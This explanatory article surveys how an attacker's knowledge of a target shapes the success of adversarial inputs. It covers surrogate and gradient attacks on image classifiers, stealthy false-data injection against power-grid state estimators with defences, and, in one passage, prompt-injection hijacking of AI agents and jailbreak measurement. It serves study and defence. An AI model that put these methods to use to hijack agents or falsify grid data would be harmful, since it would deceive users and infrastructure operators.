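# How an attacker's knowledge of a target decides whether deceptive inputs succeed

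## What an attacker can know about an observer

A deceptive input is one that someone builds to make an observer believe something false. The observer can be a person, but most of the research concerns machines, such as spam filters, image classifiers, the software that estimates the state of a power grid, and more recently language models that read email and web pages on a user's behalf. A machine's "belief" is just the label, estimate or decision that the rest of the system acts on. Computer scientists call this subject adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists attacks on simple spam filters in 2004 among the early examples. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that alter a neural network's answer.

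Both groups assumed an attacker who could inspect the whole network. Many real attackers cannot, because companies keep their models private. These attackers have to guess at the target from outside, and the success of a deceptive input depends heavily on how good their guesses are.

### The channel and the inference rule

A car park photographs number plates at the barrier and bills each car's registered owner. The scene at the barrier is the input, x. A camera records it, and software compresses the image and shrinks it to a standard size. These steps form the observation channel, t, and their output is t(x). A character-reading program, the inference rule f, then turns t(x) into a plate number. The result, f(t(x)), is the observer's belief about which car has arrived. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same structure to a narrower case, in which a compression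 step comes before an image classifier because compression may remove an attacker's small changes.

Suppose a driver wants the bill to go elsewhere. She alters the scene to x′, chosen from the set of alterations open to her. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write this set as Φ(x). She succeeds if f(t(x′)) equals z, the false plate number she has in mind. But she has only guesses at t and f, written t̂ and f̂, so all she can do at home is look for an x′ that makes f̂(t̂(x′)) equal z. The barrier then applies the real t and f. If she has guessed wrongly about the camera, her mark on the plate may blur away when the software shrinks the picture. If she is wrong about the reading program, the mark may arrive intact without changing the reading.

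A driver who only wants to escape her own bill can settle for any misreading, which is an untargeted error, but to make a particular neighbour pay she needs a specific misreading, which is a targeted error. In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) describe untargeted attacks as much easier, as one would expect when any wrong answer will do. Deception in the full sense is targeted, because the deceiver picks the falsehood, so success rates for untargeted attacks tend to overstate how often a deceiver would succeed.

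Her alterations also have to be small, or the attendant will notice. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images it is usually a limit on distance, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Demontis and colleagues point out that some distance measures lead to a faint change in every pixel and others to a strong change in a few. Even a tiny budget can be enough to cause an error. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that a classifier correctly labels as a robin with 98.23% confidence, then mislabels after an attack that shifts no pixel by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. In other fields the limit is a requirement rather than a distance. For example, a disguised malicious program must still be able to run.

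The attack success rate is the number of deceptive inputs that work divided by the number tried. In a targeted attack, an input works only if it produces the wrong answer the attacker chose. If the driver passes the barrier 100 times and the program misreads her plate 30 times, including two times as the neighbour's number, her success rate is 30% if she wanted any misreading and 2% if she wanted the neighbour's number.

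### Six kinds of knowledge

Demontis and colleagues describe four things an attacker may know about a classifier: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. Here the training data are the photographs of plates from which the program learned. The features are the quantities the program computes with, which might be raw pixels or the shapes of strokes extracted in an earlier step. The learning algorithm includes the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and the parameters are the numbers that training produced. An attacker who has the parameters as well as the design can calculate how each small change to the plate shifts the output. Without them, the driver can still collect photographs of plates, train her own reading program and hope that it makes the same mistakes as the real one.

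Attackers rarely know all four or none. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial malware detector. Its design may be public while its training data, collected from customers' machines, is private. It may also combine known features, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features. This is reasonable for images, where the features are pixels, but security companies often treat the features as their main secret.

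The four parts describe only the classifier. A driver with a perfect copy of the reading program still needs to know the channel, for instance the size to which the software shrinks each picture. She also needs to know about any defence, such as a check that compares the car's colour and make with the registration record and keeps the barrier down when they disagree. The same step can be both channel and defence, as compression is in the experiments of Räber and colleagues. It still helps to list them separately, because most compression and resizing is done to save space, and it alters a deceptive input even when nobody meant it as protection.

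Knowledge of the defence also separates static from adaptive attacks. An attacker fixes a static attack in advance but builds or refines an adaptive attack for the particular defence in place. Older papers may use "adaptive" differently. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) uses it for any black-box attacker who can send inputs to the target.

Tailoring an attack to its target can make it much more likely to succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as email. The testers used prompt injection, planting text in untrusted content so that the model treats it as instructions. Against an agent running on a Claude model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team that developed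 new attacks for this model reached 81% on tasks it had held back during development. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of knowing the target from the effect of spending more time attacking it, but it does show that testing only with old attacks can greatly underestimate an agent's vulnerability.

### White, grey and black boxes

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the type of model but not its parameters. A black-box attacker knows only what she can see from outside. White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but Vassilev and colleagues recommend studying them to test systems against the worst case. Cryptographers have long reasoned similarly under Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything except its key is public.

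From outside, she has two main options. In a transfer attack, she builds the deceptive input on a surrogate model, which she owns and can inspect, and then uses it on the target. This works to the extent that the two models are sensitive to the same changes. In a query attack, she sends inputs to the target and learns from its outputs. If the car park's receipt prints the plate number as the program read it, the driver has query access, and every visit gives her f(t(x′)) for one more x′.

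Researchers disagree about which of these attackers to call "black-box". *The Attack Generator* (2019) reserves "full" black-box for an attacker who cannot query the target at all. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses "black-box" for attackers who depend on large numbers of queries, and classes those with a surrogate as grey-box. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, also classes attackers with a surrogate as grey-box, and acknowledges that even its "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the training data.

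| Work | May a "black-box" attacker query the target? | Label for an attacker with a surrogate and similar data |
|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | No | Black-box |
| *The Attack Generator* | Not in the "full" version; yes in the query-limited and label-only versions | None; data knowledge is a separate question |
| *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* | Yes | Grey-box |
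| *Wild Patterns* | Yes | Grey-box |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Either |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Possibly | Usually grey-box |
| Räber and colleagues | Yes, and she may use the classifier's gradients | None; the labels concern only the defence |

In the last row, which is the oddest, Räber and colleagues call an attacker black-box because she does not know that the defence exists, even though she has the classifier's gradients. A gradient shows how the output responds to each small change in the input, and most researchers would call an attacker with this information white-box, or close to it.

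These differences in access have large effects. Suya and colleagues sort black-box attackers by whether they can query the target, how much each answer reveals, how much data they hold, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. At a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack that received only the winning label succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that received a confidence score for every possible label succeeded almost always. The driver with her printed receipt gets only the label. Suya and colleagues found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they think this may be the most realistic case.

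### Knowledge and capability

Knowing a target is different from being able to affect it. The engineer who wrote the car park's reading program may know all six parts but control only her own number plate. Someone who has tampered with every meter on a power grid can report any numbers he likes, but if he knows nothing about the network, he can't work out which numbers would form a believable false picture.

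In control engineering, *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies attackers by what they know about the system beforehand, which sensor and control signals they can read, and which signals they can alter. The attacker plans using the first two but can act on the system only through the third. Suciu and colleagues similarly distinguish between the classifier features an attacker can read and those she can change. They add that the features she cannot change may cancel the effect of those she can. For example, a driver who disguises her number plate perfectly may still be identified by the colour of her car.

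Query access does not fit neatly under either knowledge or capability. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a capability, alongside control over training data and test inputs, but attackers use it mainly to gain knowledge. A driver who starts out ignorant can become fairly well informed by visiting the car park fifty times. Describing only what she knew on the first day would understate what she can learn, so any account of the attack must also include the number of visits.

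### What a success rate leaves out

An attack's 80% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew, how much she could change the input and how often she could try.

A larger budget alone can make a failing attack succeed. Räber and colleagues raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 with the same attack method, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 39% to 6.4% for one of the compression defences they tested.

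One attack can seem better than another because the attacker using it has more knowledge. Suya and colleagues re-examined a newer query attack that needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the older Square Attack. The newer attack used four surrogate models, while the Square Attack used none. When Suya and colleagues started the Square Attack from examples built on the same surrogates, its average fell to 117 queries.

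If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this formula to a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%, but the experimenters had drawn 392 answers per request for the first and picked the most promising, while they drew only one for the second. With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a smaller model of the same family plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

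The formula requires the probability of success for each target, and an average can't replace it. When CAISI repeated five kinds of prompt injection 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each try, 25 independent tries would almost always have produced at least one success. Some cases must therefore have had almost no chance of success on each try, while others succeeded within a few tries.

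Measuring attacks also requires a judge of what counts as a success, and for language models that judge is often another program. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail in exactly half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

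*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that small tests add further uncertainty. If an attack fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be nearly 14% per attempt, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, an attacker with fifty independent tries would have a better than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

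## False measurements in a linear estimator

Researchers can usually measure how much an attacker's knowledge helps only by running attacks and counting the successes. Power grids are an exception because the software that estimates a grid's state uses fairly simple mathematics. Anyone who knows the grid can calculate how much an attacker's mistaken belief about it raises the risk of detection.

### How a control room estimates the state of a grid

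A grid operator needs to know how much power each line is carrying, but meters are noisy and sometimes fail. The operator therefore collects more readings than necessary and computes the grid state that best fits them. In the simplest model, called DC power flow, the state is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus. A bus is a point where lines meet generators, customers or other lines. Its voltage angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage there, relative to a reference bus whose angle is set to zero. The power on a line equals the difference between the angles at its two ends, multiplied by the line's admittance, a measure of how easily it carries current.

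If x is the list of n unknown angles, z the list of m readings and e the meter errors, then

z = Hx + e.

The matrix H has one row for each meter, showing how its reading depends on the angles. Writing H down requires knowing where the meters are, which lines are in service and what their admittances are.

In a small example, three buses are joined in a triangle by lines of admittance 1, and bus 3 is the reference. One meter measures the power flowing from bus 1 to bus 3 and reads x₁. A second measures the flow from bus 2 to bus 3 and reads x₂. A third measures the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 and reads x₁ − x₂. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

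The estimator chooses the angles x̂ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the actual and predicted readings. If all meters are equally accurate, the solution is x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. H describes part of the observation channel, and K is the main part of the inference rule.

The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. The operator's software raises an alarm when the residual is too large for ordinary meter noise to explain. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the test statistic ‖r‖²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The triangle has three readings and two unknowns, which leaves one degree of freedom, so a threshold of 3.84 gives false alarms 5% of the time.

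Suppose the true angles are 2 and 1, so that accurate meters read (2, 1, 1). If the first meter breaks and reads 3, the readings are inconsistent, because the third meter should then read 2. If the meter noise is small enough, the software detects the inconsistency.

### An injection that leaves no trace

An attacker who controls some of the meters can replace z with z + a. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proves that if a = Hc for some list of numbers c, adding a shifts the estimate by exactly c and leaves the residual unchanged.

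Because KH = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀH = I, the new estimate is K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c. The new residual is then z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, which is the same as the old one. The false readings therefore pass the test whenever the original readings would have, however large c is, and a stricter threshold doesn't help. The same argument works when the meters differ in accuracy and the estimator weights them accordingly.

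To raise the angle at bus 1 by 1 in the triangle, the attacker chooses c = (1, 0) and injects (1, 0, 1). The readings change from (2, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 2), which is what accurate meters would show if the angles were 3 and 1. The test can only find readings that disagree with each other, so it does not flag these. Engineers already had methods for handling several related bad readings at once, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods all start with the same residual test.

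In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated the attack on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. They first gave the attacker control of randomly chosen meters and checked whether any hidden injection was possible. With 30% of the meters, one was possible about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid but only about 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid. In the 300-bus grid, an attacker who controlled more than 40% of the 1,122 meters, or about 450, was almost certain to find one.

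An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer of them. Liu and colleagues found a hidden injection in every test grid that changed only four readings. Most buses connect to only a few others, so most entries of H are zero, and an attacker who knows H can look for the column with the fewest non-zero entries. The search took about a tenth of a second for the largest grid on an ordinary computer.

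Corrupting four meters is enough to produce some false state estimate, but not necessarily the one the attacker wants. To put a chosen error into one particular angle without disturbing the others, she typically needed to corrupt about 10 meters, and always fewer than 40 in the 300-bus grid. Falsifying ten chosen angles at once took between 55 and 140 meters. All these figures are theoretical and assume that the attacker has a perfect copy of H. The simulations did not include human operators, who might find the false state implausible for other reasons.

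### What a wrong matrix costs

A perfect copy of H is hard to get. Liu and colleagues note that a grid's layout changes often because of daily maintenance and unexpected failures, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad, in *False Data Injection Attacks with Incomplete Information Against Smart Power Grids*, add that admittances change with the weather and with transformer settings, which an outsider may be unable to see.

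Suppose the attacker believes that the matrix is Ĥ, and injects Ĥc. Because (I − HK)H = 0, her injection adds

(I − HK)(Ĥ − H)c

to the residual. Her mistake also spoils her aim, since the estimate now moves by c + K(Ĥ − H)c instead of c.

Suppose the attacker in the triangle example wrongly believes that the line between buses 1 and 2 is out of service. She expects the third meter to be unaffected, so she injects (1, 0, 0). The estimate moves by (2/3, 1/3) instead of the intended (1, 0), and the residual changes by (1/3, −1/3, −1/3). The squares of the residual changes add up to 1/3. If the meters have noise of σ = 0.1, she adds an average of (1/3)/σ², or about 33, to the test statistic. The threshold is 3.84, so she will almost certainly set off the alarm.

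Smaller mistakes add much less, because the amount added grows with the square of the error. The next table shows the same attack by attackers with different beliefs about the line between buses 1 and 2.

| Attacker's belief about the line | Injection | Average addition to the test statistic | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 5% |
| Admittance 20% too low | (1, 0, 0.8) | 1.3 | 21% |
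| Admittance 50% too low | (1, 0, 0.5) | 8.3 | 82% |
| Out of service | (1, 0, 0) | 33 | Over 99.9% |

The amount added to the statistic also grows with the square of the false change in the angle. If the attacker who thinks the line is out of service tries to raise the angle by only 0.1, she adds 0.33 to the statistic, and the chance of an alarm is about 9%. Her mistake about the line therefore limits how far she can shift the angle without a high risk of an alarm, while an attacker with the right matrix has no such limit in this model.

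An attack is harder to hide over many runs of an estimator than in a single run. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) describes estimators that run every few minutes on new readings. Over ten runs with independent noise, an attacker with a 21% chance of detection per run would set off at least one alarm about 91% of the time, compared with 40% if there were no attack. An operator who looked at the residuals of all ten runs together could detect the attack more reliably, because averaging reduces the noise but not the error the attacker introduced.

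But an alarm does not always identify the false meter. In the triangle, all three residuals change by the same amount, and removing any one reading would make the other two consistent, so the operator knows that something is wrong but can't tell from these readings alone which meter is false.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

Some errors in Ĥ do not add to the residual. If the attacker overestimates every admittance by 20%, she injects 1.2Hc. This equals H(1.2c), so it passes the test and shifts the estimate 20% further than she intended. In general, an error in Ĥ does not expose her as long as her injection stays in the column space of H, the set of all readings that the grid could produce if the meters had no noise.

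Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad identify a case in which an attacker needs to know the admittances of only the lines in one cut, a set of lines whose removal would split the grid into two separate parts. She shifts every angle on one side of the cut by the same amount. The angle differences within each part stay the same, so only the flows across the cut change. The attack on bus 1 in the triangle is an example, since it changes the flow on only the two lines that meet there. Her injection does not depend on what she believes about the admittance of the line from bus 2 to the reference bus.

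Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad also simulated attackers who do not know any complete cut. Their attacker knows roughly how likely each of her errors is and chooses a false state that depends as little as possible on the uncertain lines. In a 118-bus grid, with the threshold set for 2.5% false alarms, one such attack set off the alarm in 3.5% of 1,000 simulated cases. They then tried 20 combinations of grid layout and uncertainty, with the attacker's admittances mostly within 20% of the true values, and the chance of detection was below 10% in all but one. An attacker needs less knowledge if she can choose which lie to tell. The attacker in the table above, who is also wrong by 20%, does worse because she insists on a particular lie about a line she has misjudged.

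### Learning from recorded readings

An attack is possible even without knowing anything about the lines, including their admittances. In the triangle, the third reading always equals the first minus the second, apart from noise. Someone who records the meters for a while can notice this pattern and conclude that adding 1 to the first reading requires adding 1 to the third, which gives the injection (1, 0, 1).

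Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. The readings vary as demand changes through the day, but apart from noise they stay within the column space of H. With enough recordings, an attacker can use statistical methods to find the n directions in which the readings vary and combine them into a matrix U with the same column space as H. Kim and colleagues proved that she can construct a hidden injection from U alone whenever one is possible with the meters she controls. For some grid layouts, she needs recordings from only some of the meters.

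An attacker who has only U knows less than one who has H. The estimated flows are Hx̂, and a hidden injection a shifts them by exactly a, so with U she knows how she will change the operator's estimate of every metered flow. She does not know which angles correspond to those flows, or what the operator will conclude about a line without a meter. To falsify either, she still needs information about the grid itself.

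The method also assumes that H stayed the same while she was recording. If a line went out of service halfway through, her recordings come from two different column spaces. Noise also adds error to U, which has the same kind of effect on the residual as a mistaken admittance.

### Where the linear result weakens

Real grids are nonlinear. In the more accurate AC model, the power on a line depends on the sine of the angle difference and on the voltages at both ends, so the readings are z = h(x) + e for some nonlinear function h. H is a linear approximation to h that is valid only near one state. To make her false readings consistent with each other, the attacker would have to inject h(x + c) − h(x), which depends on the grid and on the current state x, and x changes all the time.

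The approximation fails especially when the false measurements are large. A sine cannot exceed 1, so the power a line can carry is limited, but under the linear model the attacker can claim any amount. The AC estimator also finds its answer step by step, and it may not reach one if the readings are too strange. Liu and colleagues, who used only the DC model, warn that their attacks might have limited effect on large grids for this reason.

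In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested false measurements on real control-centre software that uses a nonlinear estimator. They supplied it with a simulated grid of 27 buses and 40 lines and tried to falsify the flow on one line, which was carrying 14.8 megawatts (MW) towards the metered end. When they changed only that reading, the software accepted errors of up to 20 MW but detected and removed the reading when the error exceeded 30 MW. They then used the DC model to calculate coordinated changes to seven readings at five substations. These changes raised no bad-data alarm even when the error was 150 MW, more than half of the line's nominal value of 260 MW.

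The software's estimate was also close to the false reading, at 137.5 MW for a reading of 135.2 MW. At an error of 200 MW, the estimator failed to produce an estimate, which an operator would presumably notice.

These results come from one grid and one target line, and the attackers were well informed about nearly everything except the current state. They knew the layout, the available readings and the facts built into the software, such as that a transformer generates no power. Their matrix still left out the voltages, the current angles and several properties of the lines, but these omissions made little difference until the false change to the measurements was very large. The part of the software that checks what would happen if equipment failed did react, giving 27 warnings at 150 MW, compared with 2 before the attack.

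An attacker can also succeed with an outdated matrix. Teixeira and colleagues proved, for a linearised model, that an injection stays hidden when conditions change elsewhere in the grid, as long as the lines whose flow readings it falsifies are unaffected. Kim and colleagues also tested their learned attacks against a nonlinear estimator, in grids of 14 and 118 buses. They report that the attacks performed well, but have no proof that this will always happen. In these tests, nonlinearity limited how large a falsification could be but did little to stop moderate ones.

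### Protecting meters

The operator can prevent hidden injections by securing enough meters. If the attacker cannot change meters 1 and 2 in the triangle, then a₁ and a₂ must be zero. Since a₁ = c₁ and a₂ = c₂, c is also zero and she has no hidden attack. If the operator protects only meter 1, the attacker can still inject (0, 1, −1) and falsify the angle at bus 2.

The same holds for any grid in the linear model. Bi and Zhang (2016), in *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, describe a basic measurement set, a set of n meters whose readings are just enough to determine all n angles. If these meters are trustworthy, the operator can detect any injection elsewhere, because their readings already determine the correct angles. This defence does not rely on keeping H secret, because even an attacker with a perfect copy can't alter the readings she would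 need to alter.

This protection is expensive, though. The 300-bus test grid would need about 300 protected meters. An operator with a smaller budget might protect only the most important angles, but finding the cheapest set of meters that does this is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large grids. Bi and Zhang report that treating the grid as a network of points and connections can cut the computing time for a medium-sized grid from several months to a few minutes.

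Some readings need protection more urgently than others. Teixeira and colleagues used a method from Dán and Sandberg's *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* to calculate how many readings an attacker would have to change to falsify each one without detection. For about a third of the readings, the number was only three or four, while some others were impossible to falsify. Adding unprotected meters everywhere raised the numbers, but every reading that had been open to attack remained so.

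An attacker may also be able to block a meter that she cannot falsify. Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015), in *Jamming aided Generalized Data Attacks*, consider attackers who block protected readings, for instance by damaging the equipment. Suppose the operator protects meters 1 and 2 in the triangle. If the attacker blocks meter 1 and adds 1 to meter 3, the two remaining readings are just enough to determine both angles. The operator has no extra reading to check them against, and the estimate of x₁ rises by 1. Deka and colleagues proved that in their model, such attacks are possible even if only one meter in the grid is unprotected. However, they treat a blocked reading simply as missing, and an operator who stops receiving readings from protected meters has good reason to investigate.

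Attackers can also exploit the response to an alarm. The software typically removes the most suspicious reading and estimates the state again, repeating this until the remaining readings are consistent. Kim and colleagues describe a "data framing" attack, in which the attacker deliberately sets off the alarm so that the software discards correct readings and keeps false ones. In the grids that Deka and colleagues study, an attacker can succeed by falsifying just over half of the readings that a hidden attack would require. The correct readings in that group are then the minority, so the software removes them as the likelier errors. An attack that would normally require ten meters needs only six, provided that the remaining readings still determine the state.

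### Changing the grid on purpose

An operator can try to make the attacker's knowledge out of date instead of restricting what she can alter. In a moving-target defence, the operator changes the admittances of some lines, using devices built to control power flow, and updates the estimator to match. *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid* (2024) defines a stealth attack as one that changes the estimate but not the residual. If H′ is the new matrix, an injection based on the old one is stealthy by this definition only if it also lies in the column space of H′.

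Suppose the operator of the triangle raises the admittance of the line between buses 1 and 2 from 1 to 1.2. An attacker with the old matrix still injects (1, 0, 1), when she should now inject (1, 0, 1.2). This error adds about 1 to the test statistic and raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 17%. If the admittance were 1.5, the chance would be 57%.

The operator has to choose the change carefully. Multiplying all three admittances by the same number gives a new H but the same column space, so every old attack stays hidden. Changing only the admittance of the line from bus 2 to the reference bus does not expose an attack on bus 1, because the attacker never needed to know that admittance. Even after the change to 1.2, an attacker who raises both angles equally can inject (1, 1, 0) undetected, because this attack does not alter the flow between buses 1 and 2.

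Some gap of this kind is unavoidable in a grid with so few meters. The old and new column spaces each have n dimensions and lie within the m-dimensional space of all possible readings, so they must share at least 2n − m dimensions, which is one in the triangle. To leave no old attack hidden, the operator needs at least twice as many readings as unknown angles, and changes that affect every part of the grid.

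Unlike protecting meters, this defence works only while the attacker doesn't know the new settings. The settings act like a cryptographic key, but every meter reading reveals something about them. An attacker needs at least n recordings to learn the whole column space. Kim and colleagues put n, the number of state variables, at around 10,000 for a real grid. At one recording every five minutes, she would need more than a month, so an operator who changed the settings every week would stay ahead of her. An attack on a small region may require far fewer recordings. If the local readings depend on only 20 angles, she needs at least 20 recordings, which she could collect in under two hours, although noise would probably force her to collect more.

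## Attacking a classifier with full knowledge or a surrogate model

In the simplest model of a power grid, one matrix describes how the estimator responds to false readings, whatever state the grid is in. No single matrix can do this for a neural network that classifies images, because the network processes pixels in many nonlinear steps. Brightening a pixel may change the output for one picture but not for another. For small changes to a single picture, though, the network's response is close to linear, and anyone who has its parameters can calculate how much changing each pixel affects the output.

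### Following the gradient

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, ℓ, a number that is low when the classifier is confident in the correct label and high when it is wrong. An attacker with full knowledge can instead keep the parameters fixed and adjust the picture to raise the loss.

To do this she computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇ℓ, which has one entry for each pixel value. An entry of 0.8 means a small increase in that value raises the loss by 0.8 times as much. A negative entry means lowering the value raises the loss. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, the gradient is (0.8, −0.2), and the budget lets her change each pixel by up to 0.1. She brightens the first by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1, which raises the loss by about 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1.

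Real pictures have far more values, so the small effects add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average gradient entry is 0.001 in size, shifting each value by 4/255 in whichever direction increases the loss raises the loss by about 2.4. The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so this rise cuts the probability to about a tenth of what it was.

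This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ).

The gradient is accurate only near the original picture, so one large step can miss better options. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current picture, moves a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and then returns to the nearest picture within the budget if she has left it. If Π stands for this return, the rule is

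xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₖ))).

When the budget limits each pixel separately, the projection moves any value outside its allowed range back to the nearest limit. For example, under a budget of 4/255, a pixel that started at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 may end anywhere from 96 to 104. If a step takes it to 106, the projection sets it back to 104. For a targeted error, the attacker lowers the loss for the false label she wants, so the driver in the car park would use the gradient to lower the loss for her neighbour's number.

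The steps can lead to a local optimum, a picture that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere within the budget. Demontis and colleagues therefore also start their attack from a second point, a random picture of the opposite class projected into the budget. Their attack searches for the best step size at each step and usually converges after about a hundred steps.

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014, and Madry and colleagues introduced PGD in 2017, along with a form of adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers train a classifier on attacked pictures to make it more robust. Researchers noticed in the early studies that a picture built to fool one network often fooled others. According to Demontis and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues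 were the first to consider using this deliberately, by attacking a surrogate in place of an unknown target.

### What the surrogate's error costs

An attacker who has only a surrogate model follows the gradient of its loss, ∇ℓ̂, instead of the target's. Demontis and colleagues derived how much this weakens the attack.

Let δ be the change she makes to the picture. If δ is small,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ,

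where δᵀ∇ℓ multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. Suppose the budget limits the overall length of the change, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as ∇ℓ and uses the whole budget, so an attacker with full knowledge chooses δ = ε∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖ and raises the loss by ε‖∇ℓ‖.

The attacker with a surrogate chooses δ̂ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖ instead. The target's loss rises by

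ε · ∇ℓ̂ᵀ∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. She gets the full-knowledge result multiplied by the cosine of this angle. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, her attack makes the target more confident in the correct label.

If the target's gradient has length 10 and the budget is 0.5, an attacker with full knowledge raises the loss by 5. If she instead uses a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's, she raises it by 1.5. To reach 5 with this surrogate, she would need a budget of about 1.7, more than three times as large, assuming the linear approximation still held for a change of that size.

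A cosine of 0.3 is far better than guessing. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative, with the target's gradient. Changing the input in a random direction would change the loss by only about 0.01. The surrogate attack is roughly 150 times as strong, even though most of its change is wasted.

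The length of the surrogate's gradient does not appear in the result, because the attacker scales her change to fit the budget. As with the power-grid attacker who overestimated every admittance by the same proportion, only an error in direction, not in overall size, exposes her or weakens the attack.

When the limit applies to each pixel separately, a similar measure of agreement between the two gradients replaces the cosine. A pixel helps the attacker if the gradients have the same sign there and hurts her if the signs differ. If all entries of the target's gradient had the same magnitude and the signs matched for 60% of pixels, she would get 60% − 40% = 20% of the full-knowledge rise.

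An attack succeeds only if the loss rises far enough to change the label, so none of these percentages is a success rate. If the label changes once the loss has risen by 1, the attackers with rises of 5 and 1.5 both succeed, and full knowledge makes no difference. If the required rise is 3, only the attacker with full knowledge succeeds. A surrogate that is almost as good as full knowledge against a fragile target can therefore be nearly useless against a target that requires a larger rise.

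### Sensitive targets and unstable surrogates

The formula also contains ‖∇ℓ‖, the length of the target's own gradient. If it is 2 instead of 10, an attacker with full knowledge can raise the loss by only 1 with the same budget, and an attacker using the surrogate by only 0.3. Developers can shorten the gradient through regularization, which makes the classifier smoother by penalizing complicated solutions during training. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient lengths are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their experiments on white-box attacks, the model with the longest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

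Demontis and colleagues' third factor is the variance of the surrogate's loss across training sets, meaning how much the loss would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same kind of pictures. If it would change a lot, many of the loss peaks that the attack finds are accidents of the sample, and the target probably doesn't share them. Strongly regularized surrogates vary less, so attacks built on them tend to transfer better, though these attacks also need larger, more visible changes to the pictures.

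An attack can also fail because the attacker stops too early. A picture that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary between two labels may not cross the target's, which lies in a slightly different place. Attackers who want the picture to fool the target too therefore use their whole budget of allowed changes to push it as far past the surrogate's boundary as they can.

The full-knowledge figure is an upper limit only while the linear approximation holds. Over many steps, following a smooth surrogate's gradient can produce a more effective attack than following the target's own irregular gradient. Demontis and colleagues saw this in some attacks that corrupt training data, and note that others have seen it in attacks on trained classifiers.

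### An experiment with handwritten digits

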